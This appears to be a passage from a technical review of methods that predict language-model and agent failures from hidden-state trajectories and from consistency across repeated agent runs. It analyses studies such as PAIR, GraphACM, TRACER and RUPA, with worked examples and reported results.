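Text embeddings capture only what a model wrote, but a path through its hidden states might hold information that does not appear in the text. Anyone with the model's weights can record these states as it runs, without extra samples or a separate encoder.

Papers use the word "trajectory" for two different paths. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, producing one hidden state per layer. A *layer path* follows one token's hidden state from the bottom layer to the top. A *time path* follows the hidden state at one layer from the start of the reasoning to the end. Only a time path follows the reasoning trace, because a layer path describes the computation behind a single token and exists even if the model answers immediately.

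### Paths across layers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, measure the layer path of a whole response. They average the hidden states of all the response's tokens at each layer, which gives one point per layer, $\mathbf h_0,\dots,\mathbf h_L$. Two features describe the path through these points:

$$\mathrm{Mag}=\frac1L\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\frac{\|\mathbf h_{l+1}-\mathbf h_l\|}{\|\mathbf h_L-\mathbf h_0\|},\qquad \mathrm{Ang}=\frac1L\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\frac{\theta(\mathbf h_l,\mathbf h_{l+1})}{\theta(\mathbf h_0,\mathbf h_L)}.$$

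The magnitude feature compares the length of the path with the straight-line distance from its first point to its last. The angle feature uses $\theta$, the angle between two states as seen from the origin, so it measures how far the states rotate, not how sharply the path turns.

For example, three layers might have the states (2, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2). Both steps have length 2 and the straight line from the first state to the last has length 2.83, so the magnitude feature is $4/(2\times2.83)=0.71$. Each step rotates the state by 45° and the total rotation is 90°, so the angle feature is 0.5. Moving the middle state to (4, 4) raises the magnitude feature to 1.58 but leaves the angle feature at 0.5.

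Wang and colleagues found that correct responses had a higher magnitude feature and a lower angle feature than wrong ones. One version of their score, CoE-R, subtracts the angle from the magnitude. In the example, CoE-R rises from 0.21 to 1.08, so the response with the larger detour gets the higher confidence. A second version, CoE-C, treats each step as a complex number whose size is the step's length and whose angle is the rotation, then averages these numbers.

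They tested both versions on seven models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, without using any labelled answers. These are the average AUROCs of CoE-C and three of the ten baselines:

| Domain | CoE-C | Token entropy | Overlap between sampled responses | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.752 | 0.661 | 0.654 | 0.523 |
| Reasoning | 0.635 | 0.552 | 0.516 | 0.466 |
| Knowledge | 0.639 | 0.549 | 0.561 | 0.476 |
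| Reading comprehension | 0.650 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.504 |

CoE-C outperforms the baselines throughout, but they are weak. The sampling baseline measures how many words the responses share, and two correct solutions to a mathematics problem may share very few. None of the ten baselines uses agreement on the final answer or response length. The score also depends heavily on how its two features are combined. For Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, CoE-C had an AUROC of 0.772, while CoE-R, which uses the same two features, had only 0.384.

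Averaging over tokens also removes the order of the reasoning. Shuffling the hidden states of a response's tokens would not change either score, so neither can show that a model switched from one answer to another halfway through.

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) follows the layer path at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its letter in answer to a four-option question. The models write no reasoning before they answer. One component of each layer, the MLP, adds a vector to the token's running state, and the running sum of these vectors is the path. Eleven features describe the path at each layer, including the size of the update, its angle to the previous update, its angle to the path's endpoint, and the straight-line distance covered so far divided by the length of the path.

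A logistic regression then predicts errors from these features and from their products with the answer's probability. One feature duplicates another, which leaves ten per layer, so an 80-layer model would supply 800 features and 800 products. Each combination of the nine models and five datasets has its own regression, fitted on 8,000 labelled questions.

In 41 of the 45 combinations, the classifier had a smaller area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) than answer probability did. The gains were largest where answer probability worked badly. The area fell from 0.505 to 0.287 for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, but only from 0.111 to 0.109 for Qwen2.5-14B. The classifier also separated right from wrong answers better among questions with similar answer probabilities. This is good evidence on the information question, at least for answers given in one token.

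It is less clear that the shape of the path provides this information. The classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples, whereas answer probability needs no training. Eusebi and colleagues also trained a larger classifier on the raw hidden states from every layer. In 15 of the 45 combinations, it beat the path features by more than two points (on a scale of 100), so the features miss a good deal of useful information in those cases. The study doesn't include a classifier trained on the last layer alone, which would show whether the path adds information beyond its endpoint.

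The features are easy to compute but harder to interpret. In one example, a model answered two exam questions with 97% probability each, one correctly and one incorrectly. Only the path behind the wrong answer pointed towards its endpoint from the earliest layers. Eusebi and colleagues likewise attribute errors on a summarisation dataset to the model committing too early. But in their coefficients for that dataset, alignment with the endpoint around the middle layers is associated with fewer errors.

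### Paths across the reasoning

Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, follow the reasoning over time. They cut a trace into segments of 500 tokens and average the hidden states in each segment, which gives points $\mathbf x_1,\dots,\mathbf x_N$ at each layer. The *updates* are $\mathbf v_n=\mathbf x_n-\mathbf x_{n-1}$, and the *drift* is the total displacement $\mathbf u=\mathbf x_N-\mathbf x_1$. At one layer, the three scores are

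$$\text{Net}=\frac{\|\mathbf u\|}{N},\qquad \text{Cumulative}=\sum_{n=2}^{N}\|\mathbf v_n\|,\qquad \text{Aligned}=\frac1{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\cos(\mathbf v_n,\mathbf u).$$

Each score is then averaged over the layers. Here are three traces in two dimensions, all of which start at (0, 0) and end at (4, 0):

| Trace | Points | Net | Cumulative | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0), (1, 0), (3, 0), (4, 0) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
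| B | (0, 0), (0, 3), (4, 3), (4, 0) | 1 | 10 | 0.33 |
| C | Eight points along the same line as A | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |

Trace B's updates have lengths of 3, 4 and 3. The middle one points in the direction of the drift and the other two are at right angles to it, so the average cosine is one third. Trace C takes the same straight route as Trace A, but its net change is half as large because it has twice as many segments.

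In the study, three reasoning models (a distilled 14B DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-14B) wrote five traces for each question from GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and a set of route-planning problems. Correct traces tended to have higher net change (mean AUROC 0.71), lower cumulative change (0.74) and higher aligned change (0.73). The highest AUROC was 0.947, for cumulative change with Qwen3 on AIME. Three measures based on the probability of the first answer token had mean AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.59.

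Vilas and colleagues also calculated the two layer-path features for the same traces. Magnitude had an AUROC of 0.795 for DeepSeek on AIME but 0.295 for Qwen3, so a longer detour through the layers was a good sign for DeepSeek and a bad one for Qwen3. It also matters which path a paper measures, because a longer path across layers counted in favour of a response in the earlier study, while a longer path over time counted against it in this one.

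Trace length is a serious alternative explanation for the three scores. If a trace's updates were all the same size and at right angles to one another, the trace would never settle on a direction. Going from 10 segments to 40 would then reduce aligned change from 0.33 to 0.16, roughly halve net change and more than quadruple cumulative change. The longer trace would look less reliable on all three scores, even though it moves in the same way. Dividing net change by the number of segments was meant to control for length, but it lowers the scores of longer traces unless their drift grows in proportion to the number of segments.

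Wrong traces tend to be longer, so some of the AUROC could come from length alone. Vilas and colleagues tested length only by choosing the shortest of the five traces, which gave accuracy 1.4 points below majority voting on average. That test doesn't show how well length would have separated right from wrong across the same traces.

The scores did save computation. The system wrote traces one at a time, accepted the first one whose score passed a threshold, and took a majority vote if none of the five passed. This used 48% fewer tokens than always voting over five, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points on average. Much of the rise comes from AIME, where the evidence is limited. Each test split had 21 problems, but the reported majority-vote accuracies match fractions of all 30, so the comparison partly depends on which problems fell into the splits.

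Another experiment stopped five parallel traces per question after 2,000 tokens and used a trained classifier to pick one to finish. This was 2.1 points more accurate than a majority vote over five full traces and used 61% fewer tokens. The classifier chose among traces for the same question, so detecting which questions were easy wouldn't have helped it. The result is therefore better evidence about the reasoning than the AUROCs, which pool traces from different questions. However, the gains on AIME were two, one and one problems for the three models, and the paper doesn't explain how it kept the classifier's training questions out of the test.

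*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, reports a similar pattern for individual steps rather than long segments. The hidden states for different steps occupy separate regions, which become easier to separate in deeper layers. The regions exist even before any training on reasoning. Before the model answered, its states from late steps predicted whether the final answer would be right. But a region for "step 3" may largely reflect the step's number, which has little to do with whether the step is sound.

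### Comparing traces of the same question

Most probes that predict correctness from hidden states are trained on traces from many questions, so they can score well by recognising easy questions without learning to judge the quality of a trace. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the signal remains when all the traces answer the same question.

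They sampled 32 traces per question from four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and a set of logical-deduction puzzles. They used a linear probe on the hidden states 15% of the way through each trace to predict whether the final answer would be right. They calculated the probe's AUROC in two ways. The usual calculation pools traces from all the test questions. The within-question calculation compares each right trace only with wrong traces of the same question, then averages over questions.

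The probe's average AUROCs on the three benchmarks were 0.68, 0.66 and 0.72 in the pooled calculation, but 0.55, 0.51 and 0.52 within questions. Less than a third of its advantage over chance remained on GSM8K, and less than a tenth on the other two. The one clear exception was the distilled DeepSeek model on GSM8K, where the AUROC fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

Several earlier studies, including *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used probes to predict success from part of a trace. On GSM8K, He and colleagues found the same early signal in two models. They also cut the traces at the same points, added "The answer is" and sampled 128 completions. When they cut the traces near the start, almost none of the completions were right, even though the probe could already predict well whether the full trace would succeed. The probe can't have been detecting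 an answer that the model had already worked out, so it was probably responding to the question.

#### Training on pairs

These results show that a pooled probe early in the trace learns mostly about the question. The hidden states may still contain other information. To look for a signal about the trace itself, He and colleagues developed PAIR, which trains on pairs of traces.

PAIR first divides each trace into steps and assigns them to a fixed number of phases, so that it compares steps at similar points in the solution. With five phases, the steps of a three-step trace would go into phases 1, 3 and 5. Each step's representation is the average state over the four tokens before the next step begins, or before the concluding phrase in the case of the last step. For each phase, PAIR then takes a state $\mathbf h^+$ from a right trace and a state $\mathbf h^-$ from a wrong trace of the same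 question, and fits a score $s$ that minimises

$$-\sum\log\sigma\big(s(\mathbf h^+)-s(\mathbf h^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. (The full objective also penalises large weights.) The score is linear, so anything that the two states share cancels out. If the first coordinate represents how easy the question is and the second represents the quality of the reasoning, a right trace at (5, 1) and a wrong one at (5, 0) differ by (0, 1). The score can learn only from the second coordinate.

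These are the within-question AUROCs, averaged over the four models:

| Probe | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, 15% of the way through | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Pooled training, 25% of the way through | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Pooled training, just before the answer | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PAIR, final phase | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

A signal therefore remains when the question is held fixed. PAIR's AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.94 across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. But PAIR reads the four tokens before a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and by then the model has usually finished the calculation and often written the result, so PAIR may be measuring something close to answer probability. The good result for pooled training just before the answer also suggests this.

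The final phase is also the last step of every trace, so these results provide little evidence about whether dividing traces into phases helps. It is also uncertain whether comparing pairs caused the improvement, because the pooled probes were trained on one trace per question, while PAIR was trained on up to 128 pairs per question. A fairer comparison would train the pooled probe on all 32 traces at the same position.

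Some of the wrong traces may not contain bad reasoning, because any output without a readable answer counted as wrong. When PAIR picked the best of 32 traces, Qwen3-4B was right on 84.7% of MATH-500 but only 80.7% of the much easier GSM8K, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.6% on MATH-500 and 87.3% on GSM8K. Unfinished or badly formatted responses could explain Qwen's low score on GSM8K. They would be easy to recognise from the last hidden states, so they may also have inflated Qwen's within-question AUROC on GSM8K, which at 0.91 is one of the highest in the study.

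He and colleagues don't compare PAIR with a majority vote over the same 32 traces. An appendix reports majority voting on MMLU, but they didn't run PAIR on that benchmark. They therefore answer a version of the information question but leave the prediction question open.

A within-question AUROC also can't cover the errors that matter most for that question. It needs at least one right trace and one wrong trace, so it leaves out every question on which all 32 traces were wrong, including those with self-consistent errors, which comparing sampled answers doesn't detect. A pooled probe might catch some of these errors by recognising the kind of question that the model gets wrong, as the hidden-state classifier of Tan, Sun and colleagues may have done. Knowing that a question is hard is useful for deciding whether to trust an answer, but it isn't evidence about the reasoning.

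#### Changing the hidden states

If PAIR's directions reflect the quality of the reasoning, pushing the hidden states along them should produce more right answers. When He et al. tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.6% on GSM8K, from 42.0% to 47.3% on MATH-500, and from 74.6% to 76.0% on the logic puzzles. The published percentages imply net gains of eight, eight and one questions, respectively. On the logic puzzles, the intervention corrected about 11 wrong answers but made about 10 right ones wrong.

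Pushing in the early phases had the most effect, although the later phases gave the best predictions. He and colleagues explain that an early change affects more of the remaining solution. They take the results as causal evidence that the directions carry information about the reasoning. A comparison with random directions of the same size would strengthen that evidence, because any disturbance flips some answers, and at 42% accuracy there are more wrong answers to flip than right ones.

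### Which concepts differ

A probe scores a trace but doesn't identify what separates a good trace from a bad one. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, instead build directions that each represent a named concept. They had a language model write 1,000 stories for each concept in 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. A concept's direction is the average hidden state over its stories minus the average over its opposite's stories. The cosine between this direction and the hidden state at a token measures how strongly the concept is present there.

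They applied these directions to Qwen3-8B's reasoning on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, dividing each trace into 50 equal intervals. Two features related to uncertainty started at similar levels in right and wrong traces. In right traces the uncertainty stayed lower throughout and dropped sharply near the end as the states moved towards confidence, a shift that wrong traces didn't show. Right traces also aligned more strongly with tracking intermediate results and making the reasoning explicit, while wrong traces aligned more strongly with planning, slow thinking and admitting not knowing.

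This agrees with the finding that right and wrong traces separate late, and it gives the separation a plausible meaning. But Scherbakov and colleagues highlight the eight features with the largest differences out of 1,036, and they pool traces from different questions. A harder question will lead to more planning and more admissions of doubt whether or not the model gets it right. The late shift towards confidence could also just mark the point where the model stops exploring and writes up its solution, which a reader would see in the text. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a strong reading may come from a related concept whose direction lies nearby, so the labels are better treated as hypotheses.

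### What access to the hidden states buys, and what it costs

Hidden states avoid some practical limits of text embeddings. The distance score for written traces needed a list of possible answers, whereas the scores for hidden states work on open-ended mathematics. These scores can also rate a single trace, and a system can use them to stop a poor trace early. Researchers can also change a hidden state and observe the effect on the answer, which they can't do with the output of a separate encoder.

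It is unclear whether hidden states contain more information about errors than the text does. Zur, Geiger and colleagues found that a probe could get most of the information it needed to predict the answer distribution from a second model given the same text. The studies of reasoning traces in this section don't include this kind of control. A direct test would be to train the same classifier once on hidden states and once on text embeddings of the same segments, then compare the two within questions.

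These methods need access to hidden states, which companies that offer models only through an interface don't normally return. All of the models tested here have public weights, and most are small. Reading the states takes little computation, but collecting training data can take a lot. Sampling 32 traces per question for PAIR took about 20 hours on an A100 graphics processor for each combination of model and benchmark.

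The methods also differ widely in how many labelled answers they need. The Chain-of-Embedding scores need none. Net, cumulative and aligned change need only enough labelled answers to set a threshold. PAIR used 1,000 labelled questions on GSM8K, and the layer-path classifier used 8,000 per dataset.

The methods that learn most from labels may also be the hardest to reuse. When Eusebi and colleagues tested their classifier on a dataset left out of training, it beat answer probability in only some of the combinations. PAIR's directions are specific to a model, a benchmark and a phase, and all its published tests use new questions from the benchmark it was trained on. Scores that need no training avoid this problem in principle. But the layer-path magnitude changed direction between DeepSeek and Qwen3 on the same 30 problems, so these scores also need checking on each new model.

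## Comparing an agent's actions across repeated runs

Anyone who runs an agent can record its actions, even without the access to the model's weights needed to read its hidden states. This record is useful because the agent's final message may not show whether the task succeeded. Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to move a flight to 14 May. The agent calls the booking tool with 15 May, the tool accepts the change, and the agent writes that it has moved the flight as requested, which it could also have written after a correct call.

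Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, describe an agent's closing message as often only a self-report of the actions that decide the outcome. For example, τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, grades airline tasks by replaying the run's tool calls in a fresh copy of the database and checking whether the final database matches the one the correct actions would produce. On 44 of the 50 airline tasks, the agent's messages to the customer are not graded.

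### Four ways to compare action records

Bouchard and Chauhan had each agent attempt a task once with greedy decoding and three more times at a temperature of 0.7. They reduced every action to its type, either the name of a tool or "message to the user", and compared the greedy run with each sampled run in four ways.

*First-action consistency* is the share of sampled runs that begin with the same type of action as the greedy run. The other three scores use the whole run, and each is an average over the sampled runs. For a single sampled run, marked with a prime, the formulas are

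$$\mathrm{ASC}=\frac{|S\cap S'|}{|S\cup S'|},\qquad \mathrm{ADC}=1-\mathrm{JSD}(q,q'),$$

$$\mathrm{AEC}=1-\frac{\mathrm{ED}(\sigma,\sigma')}{\max(T,T')}.$$

Action-set consistency (ASC) measures the overlap between the sets $S$ of action types used in two runs. Action-distribution consistency (ADC) compares how often each type occurs, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the frequencies $q$. This divergence is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the runs share no action types. Action-edit consistency (AEC) compares the ordered sequences $\sigma$. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, and divides that number by the length $T$ of the longer run.

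Suppose the greedy run is search, read, update. These are the scores for three possible sampled runs:

| Sampled run | First action | Action set | Frequencies | Edit distance | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, update, read | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Search, read, read, update | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Search, read, message | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Average | 1 | 0.83 | 0.88 | | 0.58 |

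The first sampled run has the same action set as the greedy run, but an edit distance of two. Only the edit score reflects that the agent changed the record before reading it. It also rates this run as less similar to the greedy run than the third one is, even though the third run never changes the record. None of the four scores includes the arguments of a tool call, so an agent that entered 14 May in one run and 15 May in the next would appear perfectly consistent.

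Bouchard and Chauhan's fifth score, the *trajectory equivalence rate*, allows for valid alternative routes. A separate model, Gemini Flash Lite, reads the full transcripts of a sampled run and the greedy run and judges whether they reach the same outcome. The score is the share of sampled runs that it judges equivalent to the greedy one. Because it compares outcomes, not actions, the score is close to self-consistency, with the state of the customer's account in place of a written answer. It is therefore a strong final-answer baseline for evaluating the action scores.

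### Do actions predict failure better than messages?

The tests covered five models (GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3) on four datasets: the retail, airline and telecom parts of τ²-bench, and the multi-turn part of BFCL-v4, a tool-calling benchmark. They measured how well each score predicted whether the greedy run succeeded.

Final-message consistency, which uses a language-inference model to look for contradictions between closing messages, had an average AUROC of 0.603. The action scores averaged 0.705, but that figure uses the best of the four scores for each combination of model and dataset, so a score chosen in advance would do less well. The published values for action-set consistency alone average about 0.66, which is still higher than final-message consistency, but by about half as much.

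The messages were sometimes a better guide than the actions. For Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, message consistency reached 0.832, while the best action score was about 0.63. For GPT-4o-mini on retail tasks, message consistency reached 0.762 and the best action score was 0.678. A message saying that the agent has issued a refund contradicts one saying that it can't. Messages may also include a date or an amount that the action types leave out.

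A simpler rival is the number of turns in the greedy run, which takes no extra runs to compute. Averaging the published AUROCs over the 15 combinations of model and τ²-bench domain gives:

| Score | Extra runs | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory equivalence rate | 3 | 0.68 |
| Number of turns, fewest first | 0 | 0.66 |
| Action-distribution consistency | 3 | 0.65 |
| Action-set consistency | 3 | 0.64 |
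| Action-edit consistency | 3 | 0.62 |
| P(True), from the model's reading of its own transcript | 0 | 0.59 |
| First-action consistency | 3 | 0.54 |

The small differences here could be chance, because single AUROCs typically have a margin of error of 0.10 or more either way. Still, the action scores show no sign of outperforming a count of turns or a comparison of outcomes. The score that uses the order of the actions did no better than the two that ignore it. First-action consistency is near chance because agents nearly always open with a message to the customer.

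The result for P(True) depends on the benchmark. On BFCL-v4 it averaged 0.79, ahead of action-set consistency at about 0.72, and it needs only one extra call to the model. Bouchard and Chauhan compared turn counts with the other scores but did not combine them, so using an action score with a turn count might still work better than using the turn count alone. More runs might also help, since the average for the equivalence rate rose from 0.63 with one sampled run to 0.68 with three.

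### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

Once two runs diverge, the agent no longer faces the same choices. An agent that opens a different booking first will see different information, and it should then act differently. A score that compares whole records counts these later differences as inconsistency, even if the agent would make the same choice every time it was in the same position.

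Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, try to separate the two by comparing only actions taken from equivalent states. A state includes the agent's current surroundings and relevant history, such as the page it has open and the products it has already viewed. The method merges matching states from all the runs of a task into the nodes of a graph, and the actions become arrows between nodes. If $n_v$ runs visit node $v$, the consistency there is the share of pairs that chose the same action, including its arguments:

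$$S_v=\frac{1}{\binom{n_v}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf 1[a_i(v)=a_j(v)].$$

If the runs are independent, the expected value of $S_v$ is the probability that two of them would choose the same action. The score for the task weights each node by its number of visitors and divides by the total number of actions in all $k$ runs:

$$S_G=\frac{\sum_v n_v S_v}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i}.$$

Suppose an agent looks around, goes to counter 1, goes to counter 2 and picks up a saltshaker. In a second run, it skips the look and does the rest. The runs never match when compared position by position, because the second is always one step ahead. They differ only at the start when compared by state, since in both runs the agent goes from counter 1 to counter 2 and picks up the saltshaker there. The nodes for the two counters each have two visits and a consistency of 1, and the runs contain seven actions in total, so $S_G=4/7\approx0.57$.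 Edit distance would also handle the extra step, but it doesn't show whether two matching actions came from the same situation.

This resembles a real example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed a task with a saltshaker in all ten runs. Five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a counter, which gives a consistency of 0.44 at the first node. All ten runs reached the same counter and took identical actions from there. The graph therefore shows where the agent's actions varied, which a single score for the whole record cannot show.

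GraphACM also predicted success fairly well. Ma, Zhang and colleagues ran three models ten times on each task from ALFWorld, AppWorld (which involves calls to simulated apps) and WebShop (a simulated shop). A task counted as a success if at least half of its runs succeeded. These are the AUROCs averaged over the models:

| Score | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphACM | 0.930 | 0.831 | 0.673 | 0.811 |
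| Stated confidence | 0.857 | 0.797 | 0.653 | 0.769 |
| Agreement on tool arguments, step by step | 0.745 | 0.804 | 0.637 | 0.729 |
| Action-set consistency | 0.727 | 0.812 | 0.500 | 0.680 |

Most of the advantage comes from ALFWorld, where run length is a serious alternative explanation. Failed tasks there averaged 46 to 48 steps, close to the limit of 50, while successful ones averaged 15 to 23. The comparison doesn't include a step count, which would probably separate the two very well, or agreement among the final outcomes of the ten runs. Length can also affect the score itself. When a run revisits a node, only its last action there counts towards the numerator, but every action counts towards the denominator, so an agent that keeps revisiting nodes gets a lower score.

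GraphACM doesn't fully remove the effect of different circumstances either. A state that only one run visits has no other action to compare, and the method gives it a consistency of zero. If two runs diverge at the first step and never reach the same state again, $S_G$ is zero, even if the agent would always take the same action in each later state. The score therefore reflects both disagreement at shared states and how far the runs diverge.

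Bouchard and Chauhan tested the first of these on its own. At each of 647 decision points in GPT-4o-mini's airline runs, they held the transcript fixed and sampled the next action five times without carrying it out. Agreement between these samples and the action taken distinguished successful from failed runs with an AUROC of at most 0.588. Only 12 of the 50 runs had succeeded, so the estimate is rough. The result suggests that much of the signal comes from what happens after a choice, and less from how firmly the agent makes it.

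### The same outcome by different routes

The ten saltshaker runs bear directly on the instability question, because the outcome was the same every time and the actions were not. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues had found that agents vary the order of their actions from run to run. Bouchard and Chauhan's results show how much variation remains when the outcomes also agree. They divided pairs of τ²-bench runs, each a greedy run and a sampled run of the same task, by whether the two runs succeeded:

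| Pair of runs | Number of pairs | Judged to have the same outcome | Average edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 1,219 | 95% | 0.74 |
| One succeeded | about 1,030 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Both failed | about 1,920 | 40% | 0.52 |

When both runs in a pair succeeded, their outcomes nearly always matched, but turning one action sequence into the other meant editing about a quarter of it. Differences in wording can't explain this, as they might if the runs were compared using text embeddings, because the edit score uses only the types of action. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customer, who responds to what the agent writes and so may reveal information in a different order in each run.

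So agents can reach the same outcome through different actions, and this variation is often harmless. It is more worrying when they act consistently and fail. On tasks that an agent never solved in four attempts, the edit score still averaged 0.50, so the failed runs had a good deal in common. Qwen2.5-7B never solved 31 of the 50 airline tasks, and its action-set consistency had an AUROC of about 0.22 on the airline tasks, so more consistent behaviour usually went with failure. GraphACM's weakest results have a similar cause. Runs in WebShop follow a fixed routine of searching, opening a product, choosing options and buying, and on some tasks the agents followed it consistently and failed every time. Comparing actions misses many of these failures, just as comparing sampled answers misses self-consistent errors.

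### Finding the critical steps in one run

Repeating a task takes time and money, and it may be impossible when the agent is dealing with a real customer. Other methods look for warning signs within a single run. The simplest averages the token probabilities over all the agent's turns, but one disastrous step in a long run barely changes the average.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, give most weight to the worst steps. They score each step $t$ by the largest of four signals:

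$$r_t=\max\{U_t,\ \alpha D_{\mathrm{rep}}(t),\ \beta D^{A}(t),\ \gamma D^{U}(t)\}.$$

$U_t$ is the average surprisal (the negative log-probability) of the words that carry content. $D_{\mathrm{rep}}$ is high when the agent repeats a recent message in both meaning and wording. $D^{A}$ is the embedding distance between a tool call and the tool's reply, and $D^{U}$ is the distance between the agent's message and the customer's response. The score for the run combines the average of the riskiest steps with the single worst one:

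$$\mathrm{TRACER}=(1-w)\,\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_{(i)}+w\,r_{(1)},$$

where $r_{(1)}$ is the highest step score, $r_{(2)}$ the next, and so on.

Suppose one ten-step run has nine steps with a risk of 0.2 and one with 0.9, while another has a risk of 0.3 at every step. The second run has a slightly higher average risk, 0.30 against 0.27. But TRACER, with $K=2$ and $w=0.5$, gives the first run a score of $0.5\times0.55+0.5\times0.9\approx0.73$ and the second a score of 0.30.

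In tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, TRACER had a higher AUROC than token entropy, stated confidence, semantic entropy and SAUP, an earlier method for agents. It did so in all nine combinations of model and τ²-bench domain, scoring from 0.673 to 0.809. The tests did not include run length as a baseline, which matters because a longer run has more chances to contain an extreme step. On airline tasks, TRACER scored 0.725 to 0.742, while Bouchard and Chauhan's count of turns scored 0.67 to 0.78, though with other models.

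The surprisal signal also leaves out numbers, so it would probably miss a model's uncertainty between 14 May and 15 May. The published comparison of design choices varies how the four signals combine within a step, but it doesn't test the method's main idea, that emphasising the worst steps works better than averaging over all of them.

Tayebati and colleagues also present TRACER as an early warning. In 97% of failed retail runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, its score crossed the alarm threshold within the first fifth of the run. But the published curves cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often the alarm would go off in successful ones. TRACER's AUROC for whole runs in this setting was 0.673. At that AUROC, any threshold that flags 97% of failures must also flag at least 30% of successes. The step-by-step alarm could behave somewhat differently, so judging it requires its own false-alarm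 rate.

### Following uncertainty from step to step

An early mistake may do no harm unless a later step relies on it. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, use this idea in a method called RUPA, which draws a graph of dependencies within one run. The nodes are the agent's steps, tool calls, and replies from tools or users. Simple rules and text embeddings link each new step to earlier ones, for example because it follows directly, repeats an earlier action, or responds to a failed tool call. The uncertainty that a step inherits is mainly a weighted average over its links,

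$$G_t=\frac{\sum_i w_{it}(P_i+Q_{it})}{\sum_i w_{it}},$$

where $P_i$ is the uncertainty stored at the earlier step $i$. $Q_{it}$ applies to links that compare the current step with the original task, and it is larger the less similar they are. The weight $w_{it}$ depends on the type of link and shrinks by a fifth for each further step back.

Suppose a step follows directly from one with an uncertainty of 0.2 and also responds to a tool failure three steps back with an uncertainty of 0.9. By default, direct succession has a strength of 0.35 and feedback 0.85. With other factors equal and no $Q$ term, the earlier failure has a weight of $0.85\times0.8^2=0.54$, more than the preceding step's 0.35, and the inherited uncertainty is about 0.63.

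RUPA then adds the step's own uncertainty to the uncertainty carried over from earlier steps, and passes the sum on. Unless the implementation rescales these sums, the score will rise with every step, even if each step is equally uncertain. Run length is therefore an obvious baseline here too, but the main comparison doesn't include it.

#### When high probability signals failure

Ma, Cao and colleagues motivate their method by testing simpler scores on Qwen3.5-27B. Sequence probability, the probability of the text that the agent wrote, had an AUROC of 0.205 on airline tasks and 0.301 on retail tasks. Stated confidence scored 0.485 and 0.523. They describe all four results as close to random guessing, but 0.205 is well below chance. Runs with higher probability failed more often, so a user who trusted the score in the normal way would have tended to keep the wrong runs. The score still contained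 information about failure, since reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.795.

Looping could cause this reversal, because an agent that is stuck tends to repeat itself and language models assign high probability to repeated text. Ma, Cao and colleagues found that the riskiest steps of failed runs had an average repetition score of 0.981, but they didn't test whether repetition explains the reversal. In their main results, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.547 for the same model on τ²-bench as a whole.

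Some of that discrepancy could come from how turns are combined. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan got an AUROC of 0.725 from the average sequence probability over all turns and 0.228 from the first turn alone. Of their 240 results for scores based on token probabilities, 91 were below 0.5, and for 21 of these the whole 95% interval was below 0.5. The reversal is therefore real in some settings, but it isn't consistent enough to rely on flipping the score.

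#### What the dependency graph adds

RUPA had the highest average AUROC for each of six open models on τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and GAIA, beating the next-best method by 0.010 to 0.048. Replacing the dependencies with random links lowered the average for MiniMax-M2.7 from 0.718 to 0.681, so the choice of links matters. The same experiments also tested TRACER independently. On τ²-bench it averaged 0.66 over the six models, against 0.65 for plain token entropy, a much smaller advantage than in its original paper.

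The strongest evidence for RUPA comes from using it to choose actions. At each step, the agent sampled several candidate actions and took the one with the lowest risk. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen3.5-27B solved 21.3% of tasks this way, compared with 14.1% when choosing by entropy and 10.5% when choosing at random. The candidates at each step share the same task and history, so recognising easy tasks or short runs can't explain the gain. Most of the gain might come from avoiding repetition, which has the highest default strength of any link. Comparing RUPA with a rule that only forbids repeated actions would be a good test of this.

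### A baseline that knows only the step number

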